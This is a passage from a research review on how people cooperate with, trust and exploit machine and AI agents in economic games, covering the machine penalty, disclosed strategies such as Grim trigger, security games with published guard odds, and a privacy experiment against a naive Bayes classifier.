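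Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 participants chat with GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either before every round or only at the start of each repeated game. Participants cooperated with the AI at a high rate that was at first similar to the rate between humans, but the two rates later diverged. The human data came from 108 participants in other researchers' experiment, so differences in procedure or participants may explain part of the contrast.

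*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking exception. In each round, its 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then played a prisoner's dilemma. They knew whether their partner was a human or a machine, but not that the researchers had given each language-model agent one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help their partner and always cooperated, selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the collective one, with a slight preference for their own.

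People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with cooperative ones.

Even so, people didn't treat the fair agents quite as well as they treated humans. After agreeing to cooperate, they broke their word 45% of the time with another human and 57% of the time with a fair agent. Fair agents made up for this by reaching agreements more often than pairs of people did. They also broke only about 10% of their own agreements, so they had to be far more reliable than humans to get the same level of cooperation.

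Participants broke 68% of their agreements with cooperative agents, which never broke any themselves. Because partners changed every round, defecting against such an agent had no later consequences for participants. This may be why keeping promises worked less well here than in the 2023 experiment.

Wang and colleagues report that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. The agents also differed in other ways, including what they wrote in their messages, so this correlation doesn't show that an agent would gain by breaking promises more often.

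The researchers also repeated the experiment without telling participants whether their partners were human, and the main results didn't change. The label alone therefore can't explain why cooperative agents did badly. Participants may have exploited the agents because of how they behaved, or the agents' messages may have revealed that they were machines. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, independent raters could seldom distinguish ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, but they did better than chance in most of the games once they also saw the written justifications.

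### Why people cooperate less with machines

The reason for the penalty affects what disclosing an agent's policy could achieve. If people wrongly expect machines to defect, telling them that an agent cooperates should help. If they expect cooperation but don't mind exploiting a machine, the same information could make things worse, because they would learn that exploitation is safe.

The evidence on expectations is mixed. In the study by Karpus and colleagues, participants expected roughly equal cooperation from humans and AI. Lower expectations also couldn't explain the results in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, because in chicken the best response to defection is to cooperate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants rated cooperative agents as more trustworthy than humans but still broke most of their agreements with the agents.

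By contrast, participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). As trusters, they also trusted ChatGPT less, whereas Karpus and colleagues had found no penalty in that role. In the stag hunt, both studies found a difference of six percentage points, but it was statistically significant only in the larger study. Low expectations therefore probably contribute to the penalty in some settings, but they can't explain why some trustees exploit a machine that has already trusted them.

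Guilt fits the trustees' behaviour better. In the 2021 study, players who took all the money from a kind partner reported feeling less guilty if the partner was an AI. In the comparison between countries, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, which matches the difference in behaviour. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had done. The ratings also come only from people who defected, and those who would have felt most guilty had probably cooperated. And a comparison of two countries can't rule out other cultural differences.

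People might also exploit a machine because they don't care about its payoff. The fact that nobody is harmed when a machine loses points would not explain why the penalty persisted in Spain and in the ChatGPT experiment, where a human bore the loss. The participants of Dvorak and colleagues said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, even though that person's earnings were at stake. Some people may have forgotten that a person would bear the loss.

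Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may see another person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, but a machine's cooperation as only what its makers designed it to do. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* describes a 2026 study by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza in which participants rated decision-makers on a nine-point scale from feeling to reason, giving AI an average of 8.35 and a typical human 4.33. This difference in perception would help explain why Wang's agents got so little in return for unfailing cooperation, but nobody has tested that link directly.

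The 2021 experiments count against some other explanations. If people mainly wanted to beat machines, they should have defected against the AI in the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner would have earned them more than the partner but less than cooperating. Few did. Nor did participants treat the AI like a member of a rival group, since people usually expect less cooperation from outsiders.

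None of these motives fully explains the penalty in long repeated games, where exploiting a partner can reduce a player's own payoff. A person who feels no guilt towards S++ still has a selfish reason to cooperate if the bot will punish prolonged defection, but participants in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study didn't know that it would. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people respond to such incentives when they play against machines. In their infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices especially well when the opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm. People who feel little obligation to a machine may therefore still cooperate with it if they know that cooperating will earn them more.

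## Cooperating with an agent whose rule is known

Someone who knows that an agent punishes defection has a selfish reason to cooperate, but has to work out what the rule implies to see it. Experiments suggest that people cooperate more when a known rule makes cooperation profitable, but that many stop cooperating too early, or start again when it can no longer help them.

### Playing against a known Grim trigger

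The fullest evidence comes from Duffy and colleagues, whose payoffs and Grim trigger program were used earlier as the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran the experiment with three groups. The first was 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, supervised over Zoom. The second was 149 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The third was another 101 Irvine students in a laboratory. Each participant played 24 repeated games against the program, four at each of six values of δ, the probability of another round. Cooperation was the better policy in a third of the games for the first two groups and in two thirds for the laboratory group.

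Participants had full information about the computer's rule. The instructions explained the Grim trigger rule in neutral terms, using X for cooperation and Y for defection. Before starting, participants had to answer every quiz question correctly, including one about what the computer does after a Y. The screen also showed the computer's upcoming choice in every round.

| | Students, online | Mechanical Turk workers | Students, in person |
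|---|---|---|---|
| Values of δ | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.85 |
| First-round cooperation at the lowest δ | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| First-round cooperation at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Made the best choice in every round of every game | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Switched at least once from cooperating to defecting for good | 78% | 69% | 75% |

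First-round cooperation rose steeply with δ, as expected. Only two of the online students and eight of the Mechanical Turk workers cooperated throughout every game, so most participants were not simply copying the program.

For comparison, Duffy and colleagues used other researchers' data to estimate how pairs of people would behave at the same values of δ. As δ went from 0.1 to 0.7, first-round cooperation would rise from 46% to 56% among beginners and from 16% to 63% among people who had already played 25 games. The online students responded to δ more strongly than either group, and the Mechanical Turk workers responded about as strongly as the experienced pairs.

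Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that their design reduced strategic uncertainty. That is plausible, but they compared opponents, so the result can't show how much the disclosure itself contributed.

First-round mistakes were most common just below the threshold of δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the first two groups cooperated when they should have defected. This lowers a participant's total by only 9 points on average if they defect from the next round on. But at δ = 0.85, participants still defected in 22% of first rounds, even though this reduced their expected total from 500 points to at most 290.

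The clearest mistake was cooperating again after defecting, which cut earnings from 30 points a round to 15 and brought no benefit. Just over half of the first two groups and 60% of the third did this at least once. (The paper's introduction gives 40% for the third group, but its detailed results show that 40% is the share who never did it.) These mistakes made up only 6% to 11% of choices after the first round and became rarer with practice. Still, between a quarter and a third of participants made them in at least three of the 13 games that lasted long enough to allow them.

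Duffy and colleagues suggest that some participants defected to check whether the computer would do what the screen announced, or because they pressed the wrong button. Neither explanation fits people who kept defecting. In a ten-round game, one participant defected twice and then alternated between cooperating and defecting, earning 330 points. Constant defection would have earned 390 and constant cooperation 750. Alternating can work well against tit-for-tat, so this participant may have been playing as if the computer followed that rule, which it didn't.

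Most participants also cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game, apparently because they thought it was about to end. When the chance of another round is constant, this is never the best policy. In a game that lasted 15 rounds, one participant cooperated five times and then defected ten times, earning 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

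Practice made this gamble more common in the first two groups. The gamble may have seemed to work because their games were short and luck played a large part. About one in six participants in these groups matched or beat the best policy's total without following that policy. In the third group's longer games, nobody beat that total.

These mistakes hurt the owner of an agent that plays Grim trigger, because one misjudged defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, though easier to exploit. Duffy and colleagues chose Grim trigger partly because mistakes would have been much harder to identify with tit-for-tat, since cooperating after a defection isn't necessarily a mistake against it.

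### Knowing the rule but not the best reply

The quiz tested whether participants knew the rule, but not whether they could work out the best response to it. After passing the quiz, the first two groups predicted how often they would cooperate in the first round of a game. Their average predictions were 61% and 67%, but the best policy was to cooperate a third of the time. They actually cooperated in about half of first rounds.

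Altruism doesn't seem to explain the excess, since participants who described themselves as more altruistic didn't cooperate more. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because it should make people defect more.

Advising participants to always cooperate might have helped them more than telling them the rule did. In the third group, 86% would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game, even the games in which defection was better. The study didn't test this advice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues unsuccessfully advised people to treat a bot like a human, but those people didn't know the bot's rule.

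Participants also took a seven-question test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. In one question, a patch of mould doubles every day and covers a loaf of bread in 24 days, and participants must work out how long it takes to cover half the loaf. The intuitive answer is 12 days, but the correct answer is 23. Higher scorers earned more points and were less likely to cooperate after defecting. They also responded more to δ. Among Mechanical Turk workers with above-median scores, cooperation rose by an estimated 63 percentage points between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.7, compared with 33 points among the others. There is weaker evidence that high scorers were more likely to gamble on when a game would end.

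Duffy and colleagues explain these differences with a model of inattention. In this model, a person starts with a default estimate, d, of how much more cooperation earns than defection, based on experience outside the laboratory. Thinking about the game then gives them a noisy signal, s, of the true difference. They combine the two into a new estimate,

P = λs + (1 − λ)d, where λ = σ²/(σ² + σᵢ²),

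and cooperate if P is above zero. Here σ² measures how uncertain the default estimate is, and σᵢ² measures the noise in person i's signal. The weight λ is close to 1 for someone who understands the game well and close to 0 for someone who barely follows it.

Suppose two people each have a default of +30 points and receive an accurate signal. At δ = 0.4, constant cooperation earns 15 points less than constant defection. A person with a λ of 0.5 estimates the difference at +7.5 and wrongly cooperates, while a person with a λ of 0.8 estimates it at −6 and defects. At δ = 0.1, cooperation earns 40 points less, and both people defect. In the data, too, mistakes clustered near the threshold, and low scorers made more of them.

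The model also predicts that people with a weaker grasp of the game will rely more on their own habits. Duffy and colleagues used self-reported patience as a rough measure of people's default attitude to cooperation. More patient participants cooperated more, but only among those with low test scores. This link was clear among the online students, marginal among the Mechanical Turk workers, and present in the third group. Patience was one of seven traits in the analysis, so chance could easily have produced the correlation in one group, but less easily in all three.

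### A hint about a conditional rule

An older experiment did vary what people knew about the same program. Pool and Grofman describe it in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, an undated manuscript that seems to come from the late 1970s. In the experiment, 41 West Germans aged 15 to 21 each played three 100-round games against a computer. Participants won 5 pfennigs if both sides cooperated and nothing if both defected. They won 8 if they defected while the computer cooperated, and lost 3 if they cooperated while it defected.

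The computer copied the participant's previous move with a fixed probability p and otherwise did the opposite. In some games p was 7/8 and in others 5/8. The best reply is to cooperate when p is 7/8 and to defect when it is 5/8. Cooperating always costs the participant 3 pfennigs in the current round, but it raises the chance that the computer will cooperate in the next round from 1 − p to p. The computer's cooperation is worth 8 pfennigs to the participant, so cooperating earns more overall if 8(2p − 1) is greater than 3, that is, if p is above 11/16. Constant cooperation therefore earns 3 pfennigs a round more than constant defection when p is 7/8, and 1 pfennig less when p is 5/8.

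Some participants received a hint, presented as news from "a spy in the computer room", that the computer kept to one strategy throughout each game. They were also told that this strategy might depend on their previous moves, in which case each move could affect what the computer did later. The hint didn't mention copying or give the value of p, so it fell well short of full disclosure.

| Share of rounds in which participants cooperated | p = 7/8 (cooperation pays) | p = 5/8 (defection pays) |
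|---|---|---|
| All games, no hint | 43% | 25% |
| All games, hint | 55% | 37% |
| First game, no hint | 37% | 32% |
| First game, hint | 55% | 30% |
| Second game, no hint | 45% | 17% |
| Second game, hint | 51% | 47% |

Across all the games, participants cooperated more with the computer that copied them more often, whether or not they had the hint. The hint raised cooperation with both versions by about 12 percentage points, so it didn't make people better at recognising when cooperation was to their advantage.

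Results from the first game alone are more favourable. The hint raised cooperation by 19 points where cooperating was beneficial and made almost no difference where it wasn't. One would expect this pattern if the hint helped people discover the rule, but the statistical evidence for the pattern was only suggestive.

Much of the unprofitable cooperation came in the second game, from participants who had the hint and had just played against the 7/8 computer. They still cooperated in 47% of rounds against the 5/8 computer, whereas participants without the hint cut their cooperation to 17%. Perhaps the hint encouraged people to settle on a theory in the first game and keep it when the computer changed. But this explanation is speculative, because only six participants had the hint and played the 7/8 computer first.

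The hint was true of both versions of the computer, even though the best replies to them were opposite. Telling Pool and Grofman's participants the value of p would have given them all the information they needed to find the best reply, but the Grim trigger experiment suggests that many would still have made mistakes.

### When other people are involved

A known rule can also affect how people treat one another. If two selfish players know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, both should defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. But in 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that this reasoning can fail if each player thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat. A player may then gain by cooperating early to keep the other cooperating, and even a selfish player may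 want to be mistaken for a tit-for-tat player.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave participants a known chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat. According to March, people cooperated more when this chance was 50% than in sessions without computers, including those in which they kept the same human partner. Participants met the program about half the time, so its play, rather than the announcement, may have caused some of the increase. People also had reasons to cooperate besides selfish calculation. Andreoni and Miller found that some people kept cooperating through 200 one-round games in which they couldn't build a reputation, and concluded that a significant number of them were altruistic.

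Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, studied how people act when a known rule responds to everyone's behaviour. They put people and programs into communities of 12 and randomly divided each community into new groups every round to play a prisoner's dilemma. A round of full cooperation paid everyone one point, and in the main version defecting paid an extra half point. Each program cooperated until anyone in its group, human or program, defected, and then it defected for the rest of the game. Participants read this rule in full.

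In some communities, one person played with 11 programs. In groups of six, a single defection makes five programs start defecting at once, and they soon cause the rest to defect. In pairs, it affects only one program at first, so a defector can profit from the others for longer. With δ at 0.75, steady cooperation is the best reply in groups of six but not in pairs. Participants cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. Both sets of participants had read the same rule, so they can't simply have been copying it.

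The participants in groups of six also improved with practice, from 73% cooperation in the first half of the session to 87% in the second. Playing about 18 games under identical conditions may have helped. In the Grim trigger experiment, playing four games in a row at the same δ did not produce a similar improvement.

Cooperation fell when people replaced some of the programs, although δ, the payoffs and the group size stayed the same. With two people and ten programs, participants cooperated 42% of the time. With six people and six programs, they cooperated only 6% of the time in one session and 10% in another. Universal cooperation was still an equilibrium in these communities, but it required people to trust each other as well as the programs.

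Duffy and Xie attribute this result to strategic uncertainty about the other people. That is probably part of the explanation, but participants' first-round choices didn't differ significantly between the treatments, so they don't seem to have started out more cautious. The programs themselves may account for much of it, because they spread each human defection through the community and made it pointless for anyone else to keep cooperating. Disclosing such a rule to one careful person won't protect them from other people's mistakes.

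People can fail to make use of a known rule even in a very simple game, so uncertainty isn't the whole problem. In *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016) had player A choose between a safe option and relying on player B. In one version, the safe option pays A 9.75. Relying on B pays A 10 if B makes the choice that is also better for B, and 3 otherwise. In an earlier experiment with these payoffs, people in B's role made that choice 81% of the time. Relying on them would have earned A about 8.65 on average, so preferring the safe option was reasonable.

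Hanaki and colleagues then replaced player B with a computer and told participants that it "chooses r at each round, without exception", where r is the reliable choice. Relying on B now always paid 10. Participants didn't need to remember earlier rounds or weigh future ones, yet many still took the safe option. In the version above, this cost them only 0.25, but in other versions it cost 1.50. Participants who did better on a test of abstract reasoning responded more to whether player B was a person or the predictable computer.

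A larger experiment on human–algorithm cooperation may not show how much disclosure matters, because its public plan doesn't mention telling participants the algorithm's rule. Bigoni (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game*, planned 1,360 observations of a game in which cooperation increases the total payoff but each player is tempted to stop first and take the larger share. Participants could revise their strategies over five days, playing against either people or an algorithm.

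### Agents that explain themselves to teammates

When a person and an agent share a goal, knowing the agent's rule might help them divide the work. It might also encourage the person to do their share. Tulli, Correia and colleagues (2019) looked for this second effect in *Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork*, using an online game about a band in which one person and two agents tried to release successful albums. In four of the five rounds, each player chose between improving their instrument, which helped the band, and improving their marketing, which increased their own profit.

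The agents followed one of three rules: always help the band, help only after an album had failed, or help only if the person did. In the transparent version, they stated their rule in speech bubbles, such as "My strategy is to always improve the instrument." In the other version, they stated only what they were about to do in that round.

Stating the rule had no detectable effect on how often people chose their own profit over the band. Its effect on their opinion of the agents seemed to depend on the rule. On a seven-point scale, average trust in agents that helped only after a failure was 4.9 when they stated their rule and 3.8 when they didn't. For agents that always helped, trust was 4.9 when they stated their rule and 6.0 when they didn't. People may think less of unconditional help when they learn that it is unconditional, but neither difference was statistically significant on its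 own. The clearest result was that people identified more with the group when the agents that helped only after a failure stated their rule.

This experiment is weak evidence that disclosure doesn't affect cooperation. Tulli and colleagues recruited 120 people but analysed only 80, after excluding those who didn't finish or who answered questions about the game incorrectly. That left 52 people in the transparent version and 28 in the other, and as few as six faced a particular kind of agent. The researchers collected the data for the two versions separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They checked whether participants understood the rules of the game, but not whether they understood the agents' strategies. The game was rigged so that the band always won, which may have hidden the benefits of cooperating.

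*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding more carefully. A person and an agent had to build a house together in the game Minecraft as quickly as possible. The agent could collect materials and make parts such as doors, but only the person could build. The agent used two decision trees, which are diagrams of yes-or-no questions that lead to a decision. It used one to infer what the person was doing and the other to choose its own action. Each tree had only four possible outcomes.

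In the first study, 48 people watched recordings of the game with either no explanation, a short phrase giving the agent's current decisions, or the decision trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers paused the recording every two minutes to ask questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the agent was making decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next or in different circumstances.

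In the second study, 30 other people built the house themselves. Each played once with every type of explanation, in random order, and believed they were meeting three different agents. But the agent's programming was the same each time, so the comparison tests the effect of disclosure itself. The researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built the house alone.

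Novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation. The decision trees didn't speed them up, even though the first study found that trees gave people the best understanding of the agent. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one. They were also slower when the display covered both the agent's inference about them and its choice of action than when it covered only the choice.

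In theory, knowing a fixed policy can't hurt a person if reading about it takes no attention, but in a timed task it takes attention away from the work. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a helpful agent well enough, so the explanation mostly distracted them. This fits the results, but the groups were small, and because different people took part in the two studies, nobody knows whether the participants who understood the agent best also worked with it best. The disclosure might be more useful if people could study it before starting, or if the agent behaved less predictably.

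Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. Both novices and experts rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its decision trees than when it explained nothing, but the trees made neither group faster.

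## Exploiting an agent whose rule is known

Some policies give people no selfish reason to cooperate. An agent that always contributes to a shared project never punishes people who keep their money, and an agent that guards some targets less than others leaves those targets easier to attack. In theory, people will exploit such a policy once it is published. In experiments they do, but many take less than they could, and a partial description of a rule can even make them worse at exploiting it.

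### Free-riding on computers that can't react

Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each participant 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each token a participant kept earned them one cent, and each token they put into a common pot earned all four group members half a cent each. Twenty students played in groups of four people, and 32 others each played with three computers. Those 32 read that the computers followed preset instructions and that nothing a participant did would affect the computers. Before each choice, their screen showed how many tokens the computers were about to contribute.

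In the first round, the computers contributed 93 tokens between them. A participant who kept everything earned 96.5 cents, and one who contributed everything earned 71.5. Keeping everything earns the most in any single round, whatever the others do, so the number on the screen didn't change the best response. Knowing that the computers wouldn't react was more useful, because among people even a selfish player might contribute now in the hope that others will contribute later.

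Participants contributed 29% of their tokens when they played with computers and 53% when they played with people. The share fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with people.

Houser and Kurzban attribute the contributions in the computer groups to confusion, since they benefited no participant. On this reading, confusion explains about half of what people contribute in ordinary groups. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that participants may instead have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions. People who are confused should exploit a disclosed generous policy more as they gain experience, while people who follow a social norm might hold back even when they fully understand the policy.

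In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) found further signs of confusion. They told 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, that their partners in a similar game were computers programmed to play randomly. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the available money. After nine rounds with other people, participants faced the computers again and contributed between 27% and 35%, depending on what feedback they had received. Contributions fell most among those who had seen their own earnings after each round.

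When asked, only a quarter of these participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a one-round game doesn't depend on what others contribute. This misunderstanding can't explain all the contributions, because 49% of those who got the question right still contributed in the second game with computers, compared with 77% of those who got it wrong. Low stakes may be part of the reason, as the average contribution in the first game cost a participant only about 12 Swiss centimes.

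In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training to reduce confusion. Participants still contributed more when they played with humans than with computers, which suggests they cared about the humans. The researchers suggest that social norms may be the main reason for contributing to computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second of the two experiments still got a question like Burton-Chellew and Guérin's wrong, although all had passed a quiz. A person might know how much to contribute when the others' contributions are fixed, yet think their own choice could influence the others within the same round.

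Other evidence suggests that misunderstanding the game isn't the only reason people contribute to human groups. According to *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling participants which strategies maximise individual and group income had no detectable effect on contributions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) likewise concluded that cooperation and its decline are not purely the result of confusion and learning. Confusion and kindness can both play a part. Kindness towards the other players can explain why people contribute more to humans than to computers, but not why they contribute to computers at all.

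People may hold back from exploiting machines partly because they don't know whether the machines can react. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants were not told how a computer opponent worked, and they cooperated with it about as often as with a person. They defected 16% more against a roulette than against a person. The researchers suggest that participants thought the computer, unlike the roulette, might take their earlier choices into account. The study compared opponents, not levels of disclosure, so it only hints at how explaining the computer's rule would have changed participants' choices.

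### Attacking a defender whose odds are public

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target and places them at random, with probabilities that an attacker can learn. The defender is a Stackelberg leader, so in theory it should choose the probabilities that work best against an attacker who knows them. Software based on such games has helped schedule security at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007.

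Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested several such policies on Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant had to open one of eight gates, three of which had guards. The screen showed the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, the prize for finding no guard and the penalty for finding one. Participants faced ten policies for each set of prizes, in random order, and got no feedback until the end, so they could learn about each policy only from the odds on the screen.

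The table shows two of the policies for one set of prizes. Policy A is optimal in theory against an attacker who always maximises expected points, while Policy B allows for the attacker making mistakes.

| Gate | Attacker's prize / penalty | Defender's points if guarded / unguarded | A: chance of guard | A: share choosing gate | B: chance of guard | B: share choosing gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
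| 1 | 10 / −7 | 2 / −8 | 49% | 17% | 57% | 3% |
| 2 | 8 / −4 | 6 / −10 | 53% | 6% | 58% | 9% |
| 3 | 3 / −6 | 7 / −3 | 15% | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 7 / −8 | 7 / −1 | 36% | 1% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | 6 / −4 | 8 / −10 | 44% | 5% | 51% | 1% |
| 6 | 7 / −2 | 8 / −5 | 59% | 23% | 47% | 33% |
| 7 | 8 / −9 | 6 / −2 | 37% | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| 8 | 2 / −3 | 9 / −5 | 7% | 36% | 18% | 6% |

Under policy A, every gate gives the attacker an average of 1.6 to 1.7 points. The theory assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose the gate that is best for the defender. Here that is gate 6, where the defender would average about 2.7 points. But only 23% of participants chose it, while 36% chose gate 8, which had the fewest guards and where the defender lost an average of 4.0 points. Weighting each gate by the share of participants who chose it gives the defender an average of about −1.6 points.

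These participants gave up almost nothing, because all the gates were nearly equally good for them. Policy A failed mainly because it depended on attackers breaking ties in the defender's favour. A defender can try to avoid this by making its preferred gate slightly more attractive, but that works only if people notice small differences.

People did notice large changes in the odds. When a third policy reduced the chance of a guard at gate 4 to 6%, half the participants chose that gate, compared with 1% of participants under policy A. The prizes were the same and nobody had any feedback, so the published odds must have caused the difference.

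Even when one gate was clearly the best, many people chose another. Under policy B, gate 4 was worth 3.9 points on average and gate 6 was worth 2.8, but slightly more people chose gate 6, perhaps because its penalty was much smaller. Across all the policies and prizes in the main experiment, people missed the gate with the highest expected value 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% if they had chosen at random. The 67% overstates how badly people played, because it includes choices of gates that were nearly as good as the best one.

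### Publishing a policy for people who make mistakes

Policy B assumes that people are more likely to choose better gates but don't always choose the best one. This model is called quantal response. If gate i is worth Uᵢ points on average to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum covers all the gates. The parameter λ measures how sensitive people are to differences in value. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the best response. Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.76 from an earlier experiment and 0.55 from their own preliminary data. At 0.76, people are about 2.1 times as likely to choose a gate as one worth a point less.

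A defender who expects this behaviour has to consider every gate that people might attack and how many points each attack would lose. Compared with policy A, policy B raises the chance of a guard at gate 8 from 7% to 18%. It frees guards for this by reducing protection at gates such as gate 4, where the defender can tolerate attacks because a successful one loses only one point. Against the choices participants actually made, policy B earned the defender about 0.2 points on average.

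The policy that left gate 4 almost unguarded was designed to maximise the defender's worst possible result. It lost a little over half a point on average. It was safer than policy A but didn't exploit people's preference for some gates over others. Policies based on quantal response did significantly better than this cautious policy in all seven sets of prizes, and significantly better than the theoretical optimum in six.

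Some participants seem to have looked mainly at the chance of getting caught. In a follow-up game, the least-guarded gate had a prize of one point and was worth about 0.35 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the best gate, yet more than 10% of participants chose the least-guarded one. When the researchers adjusted the model to give that gate extra weight, the new policy raised the chance of a guard there from 13% to 35%, and nobody chose it. A defender who publishes the odds therefore has to consider which numbers will draw attention, as well as which gates are valuable.

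The best policy to publish may also differ from the best one to keep secret. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had students choose one of eight doors to attack after seeing either zero, five or 20 guard placements, or the exact probabilities. Students who saw no information seem to have assumed that the guards were spread evenly, so the defender could do better by concentrating guards on the doors they would choose. In one game, this raised the defender's average result from −1.46 to 0.70. When students saw the probabilities, heavily concentrated policies did badly because students could choose the less guarded doors.

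Even when the exact probabilities were published, the theoretically optimal policy earned the defender an average of −2.19 in one game, compared with −0.33 for a policy that allowed for attackers' mistakes. The researchers had designed this game so that small departures from the attackers' expected choice would greatly reduce the defender's payoff. In another game, where such departures had less effect, the theoretical optimum beat the other policies in the original comparison, although a later version of the policy that allowed for mistakes did slightly better.

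### Hiding data from a classifier

Sometimes the part of a rule that people need is difficult to extract from data. In an online experiment, 970 people in the United States tried to stop an algorithm from guessing facts about them. They answered six questions with two main options each, about their gender, marital status, children, music listening, favourite ice cream and view of nuclear power. In each of four rounds, the researchers picked one answer as the target, and participants decided which of the six answers to hide. They started each round with £3.20, paid 20 pence for every answer they hid, and lost £2 multiplied by the probability that the algorithm assigned to their true answer.

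The algorithm was a naive Bayes classifier. It started with how common each target answer was among about 500 earlier respondents, then treated each answer a participant revealed as independent evidence. Answers about ice cream and music were almost unrelated to the other answers, so participants should have hidden only the target in those rounds. Marriage and children were linked, so a married parent should have hidden both, but an unmarried parent should have revealed the children to make the algorithm more likely to guess that they were married.

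All participants read that the algorithm would use the answers they revealed to work out the target. A randomly chosen group also read that it had learned from about 500 people's answers to the same questionnaire and used correlations between those answers. For example, the text said the algorithm could detect a difference between women and men in how much music they listened to. The text didn't list the correlations or explain how the algorithm combined them, so this group still lacked the numbers needed to find the best reply.

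| Target answer | Made the best choice without the extra text | Made the best choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 50% | 37% |
| Music | 43% | 32% |
| Marital status | 34% | 32% |
| Nuclear power | 22% | 23% |

Overall, the extra text reduced the share of best choices from 37% to 31%. The decline came mainly from the ice cream and music rounds, in which participants paid to hide answers that revealed nothing. The example about women and music may have misled some of them, but the decline was at least as large for ice cream, which the example didn't mention.

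In the nuclear power round, the text did help people recognise that gender was linked to views on nuclear power. The share who recognised this rose from 21% to 32%, and the share who hid their gender rose from 30% to 41%. Men tended to support nuclear power and women to oppose it. Hiding gender helped people who fitted this pattern but hurt those who didn't, because revealing their gender would have misled the algorithm. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

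This disclosure comparison shows that describing a method can lead people to look for patterns that aren't there. It provides little evidence about the effect of disclosing the whole rule. A table of the correlations, or a tool that showed the algorithm's guess for each combination of answers, would have given participants the missing part of the rule.

### Finding the gap by playing

People often learn to exploit computers even when they start with little information. In most of the zero-sum experiments that March surveyed, they had at least 100 rounds to do so. March also gives examples, including Coricelli's 2005 study, of people exploiting even programs that learn, some of them fairly sophisticated.

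Duersch and colleagues (2010) studied learning programs in a market where competing firms choose how much to produce. Participants outperformed many simple programs but couldn't beat a program that imitated. The programs they outperformed included fictitious play, which chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices.

For example, suppose a person and a program each run a firm with no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If the person always produces 6, a program that uses fictitious play eventually settles on 3, its best response. The person then earns 18 and the program 9. The person can discover this without knowing the program's rule, by continuing to produce 6 and watching the program cut its output.

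Now suppose the program copies whichever firm earned more in the previous round. If both firms start at 4 units and the person switches to 6, the person earns 12 and the program earns 8. The program then also produces 6, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. If the person instead cuts output to 3 while the program produces 4, hoping it will follow, the program earns more and stays at 4. Knowing this rule would spare the person some failed attempts but wouldn't give them a lasting advantage.

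When people can learn a rule through play, disclosure mainly saves them time, and how much depends on how clearly the agent's behaviour reveals the rule. In Yang and colleagues' game, an attacker who watched five rounds would have a 73% chance of never seeing a guard at a gate guarded 6% of the time, and a 31% chance at a gate guarded 21% of the time. Five rounds would therefore often be too few to tell the two gates apart. After 20 rounds, these chances would fall to 29% and 1%.

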